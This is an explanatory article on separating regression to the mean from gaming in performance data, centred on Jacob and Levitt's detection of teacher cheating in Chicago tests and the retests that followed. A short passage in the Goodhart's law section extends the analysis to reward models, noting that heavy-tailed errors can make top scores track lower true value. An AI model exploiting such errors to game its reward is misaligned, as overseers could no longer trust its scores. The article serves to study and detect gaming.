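# Telling strategic gaming from regression to the mean in performance data

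## What does chance alone do to selected scores, and what does gaming do?

Governments, companies and school systems often use performance scores to reward the top of a ranking and intervene at the bottom. The units they pick out tend not to stay there. A school that comes first in its state one year and lands in the middle the next may have been lucky the first time, with an unusually able class. Its teachers may instead have manipulated the first score, or the school may have got worse, say because two good teachers left. The published ranking would look the same in all three cases. Officials who can't tell luck from cheating may accuse honest teachers or keep rewarding dishonest ones.

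Falls of this kind are common. Each year from 1997, North Carolina honored the 25 elementary and middle schools whose pupils had gained most on state tests. In *Volatility in School Test Scores*, Kane and Staiger (2002) counted 101 awards to 90 different schools over four years (one year had a tie). Nine schools won twice, one won three times, and the rest won once. Chance can produce much of that turnover without any cheating or decline, so the first step is to work out how much.

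### The score model and the regression formula

The usual starting point splits a score into parts:

score = true performance + manipulation + noise

True performance is what the testers want to measure. Noise is the part of a score that comes from chance and would differ if someone repeated the measurement independently. Manipulation is the part added by gaming, which means any action that raises a score without a matching rise in true performance.

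Noise averages zero across all schools, but not across the schools at the top of a ranking, because selecting high scores also selects good luck. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, shows that errors average zero in any group of examinees that wasn't chosen by its scores. Award programs don't meet this condition because they choose winners by their scores.

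The size of the effect follows from a short derivation. Set manipulation to zero. Let true performance T follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and variance σ_T², and let the noise E be normal too, with mean zero and variance σ_E², independent of T. The score is X = T + E, and its variance is σ_T² + σ_E². Reliability, written ρ, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true performance:

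ρ = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²)

Now take the quantity T − ρX. Its covariance with X is σ_T² − ρ(σ_T² + σ_E²), which is zero. For jointly normal variables zero covariance means independence, so T − ρX has the same average, μ − ρμ, at every value of the score. Rearranging gives

expected true performance = μ + ρ(X − μ)

Psychometricians call this Kelley's formula. It also predicts the next score if true performance has not changed, because a second measurement has new noise that averages zero.

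Suppose true performance has a standard deviation of 8 points and noise has a standard deviation of 6. The variances are 64 and 36, so reliability is 64/(64 + 36) = 0.64. A school that scores 15 points above the mean should then score about 0.64 × 15 = 9.6 points above the mean next time. On average, the other 5.4 points of its lead were luck. This movement toward the average is regression to the mean, and the 5.4-point drop is a regression artifact, a change in scores without a change in true performance.

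The forecast is an average, and with these numbers a single school's next score has a standard deviation of about 7.7 points around it. Roughly one such school in four will therefore match or beat its first score, and another one in four will fall by at least twice the predicted amount, so a steep drop at one school is weak evidence of anything beyond chance. The mean of fifty such schools has a standard error of only about 1.1 points, so a fall in that mean three or four points larger than the forecast would need an explanation.

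*A Demonstration of 'Regression Toward the Mean'* (Reeves, 2010) examines the fourth-grade reading scores of 735 Kentucky elementary schools in 2002 and 2003. The average school gained 1.6 points, but the fifty schools with the highest scores in 2002 lost 6.1 points on average, and the fifty with the lowest gained 8.1. A straight line fitted to all 735 schools, with a slope of 0.741, predicts both groups' 2003 averages to within about half a point. This close fit is weaker evidence of chance than it might seem, because Reeves fitted the line to the same schools. Some schools must also have really changed over the year, which flattens the slope just as noise does, and two years of scores are not enough to distinguish the two effects.

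### Where the reliability figure comes from

We can't observe true performance directly, but we can compute the variance ratio by measuring twice. If two measurements share the same true performance and have independent noise, their covariance is σ_T², and dividing by the variance of the scores gives ρ. Brennan lists this correlation between parallel measurements as the oldest definition of reliability, equivalent to the variance ratio under the usual assumptions. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, similarly describes reliability as consistency across occasions of testing, editions of a test, or raters.

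The easiest way to estimate reliability is to split one test into two matched halves and correlate them. A half-length test is noisier than the full one, so the analyst corrects the correlation r upward, to 2r/(1 + r). Halves that correlate at 0.47 imply a reliability of 0.64 for the whole test. But because both halves come from the same sitting, a flu outbreak or a dog barking outside the window lowers scores on both, and this shared bad luck is counted as true performance. The method therefore tends to overestimate reliability and underestimate the expected fall, which could make ordinary luck look like cheating.

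Correlating scores from different years accounts for one-time disturbances, such as a flu outbreak or a barking dog, but it also counts real change as noise. This makes the fall expected from chance too large, so some effects of gaming could be mistaken for regression to the mean.

A longer series of scores helps separate noise from real change. Kane and Staiger, in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, correlated the fourth-grade math scores of North Carolina schools at gaps of one to five years. The correlation was 0.77 at one year and declined by only about 10 percent with each further year. Noise lowers the one-year correlation but causes no further decline, because one year's noise is as unrelated to the next year's as it is to noise five years later. The slow decline afterward reflects real drift, such as teacher turnover. If drift alone would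 leave a one-year correlation of about 0.9, the remaining gap of 0.13 is the share due to noise.

Reeves's Kentucky correlations follow the same pattern, falling from 0.74 at a one-year gap to 0.50 at a six-year gap. By the same reasoning, noise makes up roughly a fifth of the variance in the Kentucky data, so the rebound between 2002 and 2003 was probably mostly luck, with a smaller part due to real change.

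"Noise" in this sense includes some real events, such as a disruptive pupil, who can lower what a whole class learns. Kane and Staiger count such events as part of the nonpersistent component because the school has little control over them and cannot repeat them. That classification is right for forecasting next year's score.

The forecast also depends on the choice of group, because Kelley's formula pulls a score toward a group's mean. Brennan points out that an examinee has as many regressed estimates as there are subgroups to which the examinee belongs. Suppose the school 15 points above the state mean belongs to a group of wealthy suburban schools that average 10 points above it. If reliability within that group is 0.5, the forecast is 12.5 points above the state mean, and the expected fall shrinks from 5.4 points to 2.5. An actual fall of 5 points would then be double the expected fall,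 although it is ordinary when the forecast uses the state mean. The better group is the one that reflects more of what was known about the school before the test.

### Why small schools fill both ends of a ranking

For schools, much of the noise comes from which children happen to be in the grade that year. Kane and Staiger treat each year's class as a random draw from the families a school serves. The variance this adds to the school's average is the variance among its pupils divided by the number tested. The noise is substantial because the median American elementary school has only 69 pupils per grade, and the real differences are small because only 10 to 15 percent of the variance in pupils' scores lies between schools. For a school of that size, the 95 percent confidence interval around its average score runs from about the 25th to the 75th percentile of similar-sized schools.

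Smaller schools' scores regress further toward the mean. If the school 15 points above the mean had a quarter as many pupils, and all its noise came from sampling, the standard deviation of the noise would double to 12, reliability would drop to 0.31, and the forecast for next year would be 4.6 points above the mean instead of 9.6.

The North Carolina awards show how chance can affect a ranking. Among 840 elementary schools, 27.7 percent of the smallest tenth made the "Top 25" list at least once in four years, against 1.2 percent of the largest tenth. Average gains did not differ significantly by school size, but the variance of average math gains was more than four times as large among the smallest schools as among the largest. Small schools were also overrepresented at the bottom. The state sent assistance teams to schools with very poor results, and all but one of the elementary schools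 that received a team were among the smallest 40 percent.

People readily find reasons for results that chance could explain. When Massachusetts released its test scores in November 1999, Provincetown had improved more than any other district, though only about two dozen of its pupils had taken the test. The *Boston Globe* ran a long story on the changes the district had made to its teaching.

Improvement is harder to measure than level, because schools differ less in how fast they improve while the noise stays large. Kane and Staiger estimate that noise made up 13 percent of the variance in average scores for North Carolina's fourth-grade math and 39 percent of the variance in average pupil gains. Year-to-year changes in a school's average are noisier still, as the correlation between consecutive changes shows. If scores were pure noise with variance σ_E², good luck this year would raise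 the change from last year and lower the change to next year by the same amount. The covariance of the two changes would be −σ_E², each change would have variance 2σ_E², and their correlation would be −0.5. If all changes lasted, the correlation would be zero. The correlation for fourth-grade math was −0.37, which implies that about 74 percent of the variance in changes was transitory.

How much chance distorts a ranking depends on which schools a state compares. Hill (2000), in *The Reliability of California's API*, found that California's overall ranking of schools by average score was very dependable. Even for schools with only 100 to 200 pupils tested, the true decile was almost certain to be the reported one or one next to it. California also ranked each school against a hundred others with similar pupils, and the differences between those schools were much smaller. For a small school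 in the middle, the chance that the reported decile was exactly right was about 60 percent in the overall ranking but about 26 percent in the similar-schools ranking. Hill still thought the second ranking was reliable enough for its purpose.

David Grissmer of the RAND Corporation was harsher about the Kane and Staiger findings, telling Education Week (2001) that "we're picking out lucky and unlucky schools." That is too strong for average scores, but it seems close to right for a short list of the biggest gains, which includes many small schools.

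### What luck predicts and what gaming predicts

Luck and gaming can both put a school at the top of a list, but they leave different evidence behind.

| Evidence | If luck explains the high score | If gaming explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Next score of the top group | Falls by about (1 − reliability) × its lead | Falls further if the gaming stops, less if it continues |
| Bottom of the ranking | Rises by the same rule | No extra rise, unless low scorers face penalties and game too |
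| Stakes | Make no difference | Distortion appears or grows when a reward arrives |
| Average over several years | Distortion shrinks | Distortion remains if the gaming is repeated |
| Detailed records | Only ordinary variation | Traces such as improbable runs of identical answers |

The comparison in the first row can mislead, because gaming can make a score fall by either more or less than the forecast. If 5 of the points are manipulation for the school 15 points above the mean, with reliability 0.64, its honest lead is 10 points, of which 6.4 should last. If the teachers stop cheating, the next score is 6.4 above the mean, a fall of 8.6 instead of the 5.4 expected from luck alone. If they cheat by the same amount again, the next score is 11.4 above the mean, a fall of only 3.6. Persistent gaming therefore makes a school look more reliable. Manipulation that recurs every year also counts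 as true performance in the correlation between years, so a high reliability coefficient is not evidence of honesty.

Averaging scores over several years reduces the effect of luck because independent errors tend to cancel. Over three years, the noise variance in the example drops from 36 to 12 and reliability rises from 0.64 to 0.84, so a school whose three-year average is 15 points above the mean should keep about 12.6 of those points. Kane and Staiger found that an optimally weighted average of past scores forecast more than twice as much of the variance in later performance as a single year's score did. In most cases, a simple average achieved more than half of that improvement. If a school inflates its score by five points every year, its average will also be five points too high, no matter how many years are included.

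Luck also works the same way backward in time, which gives a further check. Friedman (1992), in *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?*, retells the case of Horace Secrist, whose book *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* grouped firms by their results in the first year of a series and showed the groups drifting together. Reviewing the book in 1933, the statistician Harold Hotelling replied that if Secrist had grouped the firms by the last year instead, the same data would have shown them drifting apart. Hotelling's proper test for convergence was whether the spread among individual firms shrank. (Friedman passes on a caveat from the economist Moses Abramovitz, that the test assumes equally noisy data in both years.)

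The same check works on school scores. If only luck changes the scores, the second year's top schools should have been nearer the average the year before, by about as much as the first year's top schools moved toward it in the second year. A distortion that began when a bonus was introduced would not show that symmetry.

Dependence on stakes is the most useful of these signs and also the easiest to misread. A rise in scores that follows a reward counts against luck, but it doesn't show whether teachers cheated or taught better, since honest effort also responds to rewards. Programs also often attach stakes to schools when their scores are extreme, so the scores may move back toward the average by chance. *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions that Use Test Scores* (Chay, McEwan and Urquiola, 2003) studies a Chilean program that aided low-scoring schools, many of which would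 have rebounded anyway.

### Real improvement that is too narrow

Teaching to the test falls between gaming and honest improvement. Pupils give their own answers and learn something real, but their scores rise by more than the broader skill the test is meant to measure. Kane and Staiger cite a New Jersey assessment from the 1970s in which 86 percent of students passed when the decimals to be added were set out in the familiar vertical layout, but 46 percent passed when the numbers were side by side. For subtraction, the figures were 78 and 30 percent. A teacher who knows that the test always uses the vertical layout can raise scores a good deal by drilling pupils in that layout.

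Teachers can also shift teaching time toward tested subjects. In the early 1990s, Kentucky tested science in fourth grade and math in fifth, and Kane and Staiger cite research showing that teachers spent more hours on science in fourth grade and more on math in fifth. In another Kentucky study they cite, more than half of teachers said familiarity with the state test was an important cause of rising scores, while 16 percent credited broad improvements in knowledge and skills.

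In the score model, the part of such a gain that reflects wider learning counts as true performance and the rest counts as manipulation, even if no teacher meant to deceive anyone. *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) distinguishes meaningful gains from inflated ones and classifies forms of test preparation by their likely effect on a score's value as evidence. The useful quantity here is score inflation, the part of a gain that does not carry over to other measures of the same thing.

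Narrow improvement is hard to identify from most of the signs in the table. Like cheating, it grows with the stakes, and averaging does not remove it. But it leaves no odd answer patterns, and it persists on a second test of the same kind. Detecting it requires testing the same skill in a different way.

### Two forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, covers both problems. It holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms behind it. In the regressional form, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise, so the winners' true performance falls short of their scores. In the extremal form, selection reaches cases so unlike the ordinary ones that the link between the measure and the goal no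 longer holds. The paper classes gaming by people with their own aims separately, as adversarial.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional form cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, with Bayesian statistics. The two claims are compatible because improving a forecast does not always improve a choice. Kelley's formula, the Bayesian correction, improves the forecast. But when every school has the same reliability and regresses toward the same mean, the formula does not help in choosing between schools because, as Brennan notes, the order of the scores stays the same. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, since data from ordinary cases may not show where the relationship changes.

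Even with no change in that relationship, the formula's forecast depends on the shape of the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same model, in which a score is the true value plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, a higher score still indicates higher true performance, but by less than it seems to. If the errors follow a power law, in which enormous errors are rare but not negligible, and their tail is thicker than that of the true values, then among the highest scores a higher score goes with a lower true value. This is because an extreme score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from real excellence. For anyone who uses Kelley's formula as a baseline, whether for schools or for reward models (the trained scorers that stand in for human judgment of an AI system's outputs), a fall much larger than predicted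 at the far end of a ranking could therefore mean either gaming or noise that isn't normally distributed.

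## How did Jacob and Levitt find cheating teachers in test data?

A class whose scores jump one year and slump the next may have had a lucky test day, or someone may have altered its answer sheets. *Rotten Apples* (2003), by the economists Jacob and Levitt, presented a way to estimate how often such tampering occurred in the Chicago public schools. They searched for classes that had both a short-lived jump in scores and an improbable pattern of answers. Luck often produces short-lived jumps but should seldom produce both signs together, so finding more classes with both than luck would predict is evidence of cheating.

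Jacob and Levitt used data from the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam with one reading section and three math sections. They had every answer that Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave from 1993 to 2000, along with the same pupils' earlier and later scores. They counted each year's classes separately, for a total of more than 40,000. They dropped classes with fewer than ten usable pupils, because patterns are hard to see in so few answer sheets.

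School staff had plenty of opportunity to tamper with the exams, which arrived one to two weeks early. After the test, teachers or administrators "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones. Jacob and Levitt call tampering by either group "teacher cheating." They never saw the answer sheets, so they could not count erasures as earlier investigators had. In a well-known 1996 case at Stratfield Elementary in Connecticut, for example, 89 percent of erasures had changed a wrong answer to a right one.

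### A jump in scores that does not last

The first indicator, SCORE, measures how sharply a class rose and fell back. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain over the previous year against all other classes in the same subject, grade and year. They then followed the same pupils into the next year, when most had scattered to different classes, and ranked that gain too. With ranks running from 0 to 1,

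SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class at the 95th percentile this year whose pupils fall to the 10th percentile next year gets 0.95² + 0.90² = 1.71, while a class at the 50th percentile both years gets 0.5. Squaring gives extra weight to extreme gains and slumps.

Altered answers teach pupils nothing, so the gain should vanish on the next test unless next year's teachers also cheat. If a talented teacher produced the gain, some of it should last.

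But luck produces the same pattern, since a lucky score raises this year's gain and lowers next year's. The indicator is also relative, so 5 percent of classes will always lie above its 95th percentile, even if nobody cheats. Jacob and Levitt therefore warn in *To Catch a Cheat*, their plain-language account in Education Next, that score swings alone do not justify an investigation.

### Improbable answers

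The second indicator, ANSWERS, combines four measures of how odd a class's answer sheets look. The first three start from a prediction of how each pupil would answer each question. Jacob and Levitt made the predictions with a multinomial logit, a statistical model that assigns a probability to each of several possible outcomes. They fitted it separately to every question, using other pupils in the same grade, subject and year:

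P(pupil s picks option j) = exp(β_j x_s) / Σ_k exp(β_k x_s)

Here x_s contains the pupil's earlier and later test scores and background details such as race, gender and eligibility for free lunch. The β terms are the weights on these variables for each of the four answer options. Including later scores gives good teachers some protection from false suspicion. Pupils who really learned tend to do well the following year too, so the model predicts more right answers for them.

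The first measure is based on the least likely block of identical answers in a class. For each run of three to seven consecutive questions, Jacob and Levitt multiplied the probabilities of a pupil's answers, then multiplied the results across all pupils in the class who gave the same answers. The smallest product is the class's score. Suppose ten pupils give the same answers to five consecutive questions. If each answer had a probability of 0.9, as it might for able pupils on easy questions, the product is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. If each had a probability of 0.25, the product is about 10⁻³⁰.

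These products are correct only if pupils and questions are independent, which they are not, because classmates share a teacher. Jacob and Levitt accept the error because they use only a class's rank among other classes. They acknowledge that this works only if the error affects honest classes about equally.

The second measure captures how similar pupils' answers were across the whole test. For each option on a question, Jacob and Levitt scored each pupil 1 if they chose it and 0 if they did not, subtracted the predicted probability that the pupil would choose it, and added up the differences over the class. They squared the four totals, summed them and divided by the number of pupils, then averaged the results over all questions. In a class of 20 where every pupil had a 0.25 probability of choosing each option, the value for one question would be about 0.75 on average if pupils answered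 independently, and 15 if they all gave the same answer.

A teacher who spends months on one topic can also make pupils' answers more alike, so the third measure is the variance of that similarity from question to question. Someone who changes many pupils' answers to a few questions makes those answers extremely similar and leaves the rest of the test as it was.

The fourth measure picks out pupils who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. It compares each pupil with everyone who had the same total score. If 90 percent of that group answered a question correctly, a right answer adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the pupil's total and a wrong answer adds (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. Jacob and Levitt summed each pupil's amounts over the test, subtracted the average for pupils with the same score, and added up the results for the class.

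Finally they ranked every class on each measure and combined the ranks as before:

ANSWERS = r₁² + r₂² + r₃² + r₄²

Jacob and Levitt's longer working paper, *Rotten Apples* (2002), compares two real classes. The suspect class was at about the 99th percentile on all four measures, for a score of roughly 3.9 out of 4. The ordinary class was at the 43rd, 49th, 32nd and 17th percentiles, for a score of 0.56. More than half the pupils in the suspect class gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions, and some of those answers were wrong. The class average rose from 4.1 to 5.8 grade equivalents (one unit is a normal year's progress), then slipped to 5.5. Only the pupils with the shared answers had enormous gains followed by large declines.

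In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) call their method's equal weights and squaring somewhat arbitrary. When they later checked the measures against retests, the best predictor was the measure of students getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Identical blocks of answers, though visually striking, were a weak predictor.

### Counting the surplus

Some honest classes will look extreme on both indicators by accident. To estimate how many, Jacob and Levitt made three assumptions:

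1. Cheating makes a class more likely to have both a large score swing and suspicious answers.
2. Had the cheating classes not cheated, their two indicators would have followed the same distribution as those of honest classes.
3. Among honest classes, the relationship between the two indicators is the same at the top of the range as in the middle.

The calculation is simplest if the indicators are unrelated in honest classes. Let N be the number of classes, S the share of honest classes with a high SCORE, and A the share with a high ANSWERS. Chance then puts about N × S × A classes above both cutoffs, and

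number of cheating classes ≥ (classes above both cutoffs) − N × S × A

In a hypothetical district with 10,000 classes, where 5 percent of honest classes exceed each cutoff, we would expect 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 25 classes to exceed both by chance. If the district finds 100, at least 75 of them probably cheated. The chance count has a standard deviation of only about 5, so the other 75 are very unlikely to be due to luck.

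The example also shows why the second indicator is needed. If 75 classes cheated, a list based on the score swing alone would include them along with nearly 500 honest classes. Requiring suspicious answers as well removes about 95 percent of the honest classes. Of the 100 classes that remain, 25 are innocent, and the formula cannot identify which ones. It gives a reliable count of cheaters, but the chance that any particular class on the list cheated is three in four. Stricter cutoffs would raise that chance but would miss more cheaters.

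The count is a lower bound for two reasons. First, it leaves out cheaters who fall short of either cutoff. Second, Jacob and Levitt estimated S from classes with unremarkable answers and A from classes with unremarkable score swings. Both groups include some undetected cheaters, who make S and A too high and therefore inflate the number attributed to chance.

In Chicago the two indicators were slightly related even where cheating was unlikely. Among the quarter of classes with the least suspicious answers, 2.3 percent were above the 95th percentile on SCORE, compared with 2.8 percent in the next quarter and 3.8 percent in the third. Jacob and Levitt set aside the top quarter, where cheating was most likely, and assumed that without cheating its rate would have matched the third quarter's. They estimated the rate of suspicious answers in the same way and got 2.6 percent. Multiplying 3.8 percent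 by 2.6 percent gives about 0.1 percent of classes above both cutoffs by chance. The actual share was a little over 1 percent.

Depending on the cutoffs, staff cheated in an estimated 1.1 to 2.1 percent of classes on any one section of the exam, and in 3.4 to 5.6 percent on at least one of the four. Jacob and Levitt summarize this as 4 to 5 percent, or about 200 classes a year. The narrow range gives the method some support. If the indicators were independent, sixteen times as many classes would be expected to exceed both cutoffs by chance at the loosest setting (the top 20 percent on each indicator) as at the strictest (the top 5 percent), but the estimated number of cheating classes less than doubled.

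### Is the surplus really cheating?

Jacob and Levitt first checked whether their arithmetic alone could produce a surplus. They assigned pupils at random to imaginary classes and ran the same procedure. The estimated rate of cheating came out slightly below zero, which rules out a purely mechanical error. The test is less informative about honest influences that a whole class shares, such as a teacher's favorite topic, because shuffling the pupils spreads the effects of both these influences and cheating across classes.

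Suspicious results also recurred in the same classrooms. On any one section, 1.1 percent of classes exceeded both of the strictest cutoffs. The probability was about 10 percentage points higher for a class that had exceeded them on one other section, and 63 points higher for a class that had done so on all three others. Luck that affected each section separately would not repeat like this, but a disturbance lasting all week might, so the link between years is stronger evidence. A classroom that was suspect in one year was 10 percentage points more likely to be suspect in the same subject the next year, with different pupils. The data identified rooms and not teachers, so the link for individual teachers is probably stronger. The improbability of a pupil's shared answers had a correlation of only about 0.01 from one year to the next, so habitual copying by pupils is an unlikely explanation.

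The most direct comparison with regression to the mean uses classes that had just made very large gains. Among the top tenth of gainers, classes with below-median suspicion had gained 0.59 grade equivalents more than average, and their pupils kept 81 percent of that lead the following year. The 1 percent of classes with the most suspicious answers had gained 0.93 more than average and kept 13 percent. The difference is not explained by the extra luck that bigger gains might contain, because when Jacob and Levitt looked only at the top hundredth of gainers, the unsuspicious classes had gained 0.99 and also kept 81 percent. Ordinary regression therefore accounts for a loss of about a fifth of an exceptional class's lead, far less than the almost nine-tenths that the most suspicious classes lost.

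This comparison may be flawed because the standard prediction model includes pupils' later scores. If a class does badly the next year, its right answers this year look more surprising, so the model itself could create some of the link between suspicious answers and lost gains. The 2002 retests avoided this problem because Jacob and Levitt had to choose the classes before any later scores existed.

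### What happened when the stakes rose

Until 1996, parents and teachers mainly used the Iowa scores to see how a child was doing. That year the district's new chief executive, Paul Vallas, began an accountability program. Schools where fewer than 15 percent of pupils reached national norms in reading went on probation and risked losing their entire staff. From 1997, third and sixth graders also had to reach minimum scores in reading and math to move up a grade.

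Averaged over all classes, neither policy had a statistically significant effect on suspected cheating. But among classes one standard deviation below average in earlier achievement, one policy raised the rate by about 0.4 percentage points and the other by about 0.65. Education Next reports these increases as roughly 29 and 43 percent. Classes one standard deviation above average, which faced little risk from either policy, showed no significant change. Random noise does not depend on whether a school is close to probation, so it is a poor explanation for this pattern.

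Intensive drilling is a better rival explanation. Teachers under pressure might coach pupils on a few kinds of question, which could produce similar answers and gains that fade. Several details fit tampering better:

- Suspected cheating was 65 percent less common in classes that mixed two grades, where a cheat would have needed two sets of correct answers.
- It was less common on the second math section, which sat in the middle of the answer sheet and was probably harder to alter quickly.
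- Within suspect classes, the pupils whose scores did not count in official reports were less likely to have suspicious results, although they would have sat through the same drills.

Teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50 percent more likely to be suspected of cheating, but only third-grade teachers tested their own pupils, so other differences in third grade may explain the result.

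Cheating had a tiny effect on the city's overall scores. In the working paper, Jacob and Levitt calculate that even if each additional case of cheating had raised a class's reading scores by two full grade equivalents, the citywide average would have risen by only 0.01. Cheating on this scale can determine which classes show the largest gains, but it cannot explain general improvement across a district.

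### How far to trust the extrapolation

The third assumption matters most, because nobody can observe how honest classes behave at the top of the range. Jacob and Levitt concede in the working paper that the two indicators might be more closely related there even without cheating. If so, their count of cheaters would be too high.

The assumption would have to be badly wrong to explain Jacob and Levitt's figures without cheating. A little over 1 percent of all classes were in the top 5 percent on both indicators, so more than a fifth of the classes with the most suspicious answers also had extreme score swings. Without cheating, the rate of such swings among honest classes would have to rise from 3.8 percent in the third quarter to over 20 percent at the very top. If it only doubled, to 7.6 percent, chance would account for about 0.4 percent of all classes, and well over half of the surplus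 would remain. It therefore seems safe to conclude that cheating was widespread, though the exact percentage is less certain.

Honest events could still account for part of the surplus. Suppose a class spent weeks studying the Underground Railroad and the reading test includes a passage about it. The pupils answer the same questions correctly, their scores jump, and the gain disappears a year later. In math, Jacob and Levitt found that the questions on which pupils' answers matched most closely were generally no more likely to test a single skill in suspect classes than in other classes. They could not run an equally useful check in reading, because the questions on a passage are printed together, so a cheating teacher would probably also concentrate on one passage.

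An unusually good test day could have a similar effect. If a whole class concentrates better than usual, its scores rise temporarily and its pupils give more right answers than the model predicts, which raises the second answer measure. The fourth measure is less vulnerable because it compares pupils with the same total score.

Outside monitors make it possible to measure the false-alarm rate instead of relying on the assumption. Battistin, De Nadai and Vuri (2017), in *Counting Rotten Apples*, studied Italian elementary schools, where the national testing agency assigns monitors to schools at random. The agency flags classes that combine high scores with little spread, few blanks and uniform answers. Its method flagged about 2 percent of monitored classes, compared with about 6 percent of classes nationwide. If nobody manipulates scores in front of a monitor, all the flags in monitored classes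 are false alarms.

The monitors could not show what share of real manipulators the method catches. Taken at face value, the two Italian figures imply that manipulation affected about 4 percent of classes if the method catches every case and about 8 percent if it catches half.

### Cheating that the method misses

Jacob and Levitt measured how often their method missed cheating by simulating it. They took real fifth-grade answers from 1993, altered one class's answers at a time, and counted how often the altered class exceeded both of the strictest cutoffs. They simulated crude cheating by correcting a block of consecutive answers, and careful cheating by correcting scattered wrong answers. They also simulated a good teacher, whose pupils improved on the easiest questions they had been missing and kept 80 percent of the gain.

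| Answers improved | Crude cheating flagged | Careful cheating flagged | Good teaching flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per pupil, a quarter of the class | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 6 per pupil, half the class | 54% | 34% | 3% |
| 6 per pupil, the whole class | 87% | 86% | 17% |
| 9 per pupil, the whole class | 89% | 91% | 37% |

About 1 percent of the unaltered classes also exceeded the cutoffs, so the method can barely detect the mildest cheating. Class scores vary so much from year to year that a small artificial boost is hard to distinguish from normal variation. This is the main reason to treat the 4 to 5 percent figure as a minimum.

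The last column shows that a teacher who raised every pupil's score by nine questions would have a 37 percent chance of being wrongly suspected of cheating. Gains that large occur in only about one class in a thousand, so these errors hardly affect the citywide estimate. They matter more if a district wants to punish individuals, because they would fall on the teachers it should most want to keep.

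The estimate excludes some cheating by design. In many classes, nearly every pupil's answers ended with the same letter repeated many times. Wrong guesses carried no penalty, so this pattern suggests that staff had filled in the blanks. Jacob and Levitt left it out because a teacher could claim to have taught it as a test-taking strategy. The estimate also misses cheating when the next year's teacher cheats for the same pupils, because their scores then don't drop.

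Giving pupils extra time leaves no obvious mark on their answers, so detecting it requires other records, such as timing data. The Chicago Board of Education Office of Inspector General's *OIG Performance Review* examined timing data, focusing on a later Chicago test in spring 2018. It found worrying numbers of very long test sessions and frequent pauses, and unusually high gains were more common where these occurred. Slow, careful pupils might also produce long sessions and good scores, so timing data can suggest where to investigate but don't prove that anyone cheated.

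## What did retesting the suspect classrooms show?

Suspicious answers can suggest cheating, but a retest, meaning a second test of the same pupils soon after the first, is a much better measure of what they know. In spring 2002 Arne Duncan, the new head of the Chicago public schools, invited Jacob and Levitt to choose classes for a retest. If staff had altered a class's answer sheets in May, its score should fall sharply a few weeks later, when staff could no longer get at the sheets.

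The district had run retests for years and had rarely acted on the results. In 2001, the Chicago Reporter described how the district audited about 120 classes each spring, some with suspicious results and others picked at random. Philip Hansen, the chief accountability officer, said that pupils rarely scored as well the second time. The retest didn't count for them, and some got nervous or angry when school board staff came to give it. One principal complained that the district had audited the same teacher three years in a row and had confirmed the high gains every time. A lower score on a retest could mean that someone had cheated, that the pupils weren't trying, or that luck had raised their first score.

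### Suspects and controls

To separate these explanations, Levitt asked to retest classes that looked honest as well. Duncan agreed on the spot, as Levitt recalled years later in a Freakonomics interview with him. The budget covered at most 120 classes, well short of the 200 or so that Jacob and Levitt believed were cheating each year. In the end the district retested 117:

- 51 classes with unusually large gains and suspicious answers
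- 21 classes with suspicious answers but ordinary gains, the pattern to expect if a weak teacher cheats to hide how little the pupils have learned
- 4 classes that anonymous callers had accused of cheating
- 17 classes with large gains and ordinary answers (the large-gain controls)
- 24 classes drawn at random from the rest (the random controls)

The 76 classes in the first three groups were the suspects. To qualify on suspicious answers, a class generally had to rank in the top few percent of the city in at least one subject. None of the four classes that had been accused would have qualified on that basis.

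Specially trained staff from the district's accountability office gave the retest three to four weeks after the official exam. They used a different version of the test and closely guarded the answer sheets. They also told pupils that the result would not affect them, which gave the pupils little reason to try.

Jacob and Levitt did not fully control which classrooms were retested. They supplied a longer list, and district staff chose from it, limiting the number of classes per school because principals objected. A few principals and parents refused. If refusals were more common where cheating had occurred, the results understate the cheating.

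The table gives average changes in the test's standard score points. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year. In 2002 the average gain across the city was 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in math.

| Group | Reading gain, 2001 to 2002 | Reading change on retest | Math gain, 2001 to 2002 | Math change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects, large gains | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspects, ordinary gains | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
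| Suspects, anonymous tips | 26.2 | −6.8 | not retested | not retested |
| Large-gain controls | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Random controls (both subjects pooled) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

On average, the suspect classrooms with large gains lost more than a year's progress in reading, while the large-gain controls kept all of their reading gains and nearly all of their math gains. These averages don't depend on a few extreme classes. The worst reading result among the large-gain controls was a fall of 7 points. More than 80 percent of the suspect classrooms with large gains fell further than that, and one fell by 54 points, about three years' progress.

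### Could luck or low effort explain the falls?

Regression to the mean can erase a group's lead over the average, but it shouldn't push the group below the average. The suspect classrooms with ordinary gains are therefore especially informative, because they had almost no lead to lose. In math, their gains were 0.4 points above the city average, and their scores fell 10.5 points on the retest. In reading, their gains were 2.3 points above the average, and their scores fell 8.8 points.

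The drop in scores could still be innocent if these were weak classes that normally gain far less than average and happened to have a very good day in May. But a good day should not make pupils get hard questions right and easy ones wrong, and that pattern was the best predictor of the drop. With the other answer measures held equal, classes in the top 1 percent for this pattern lost roughly 10 points more on the retest.

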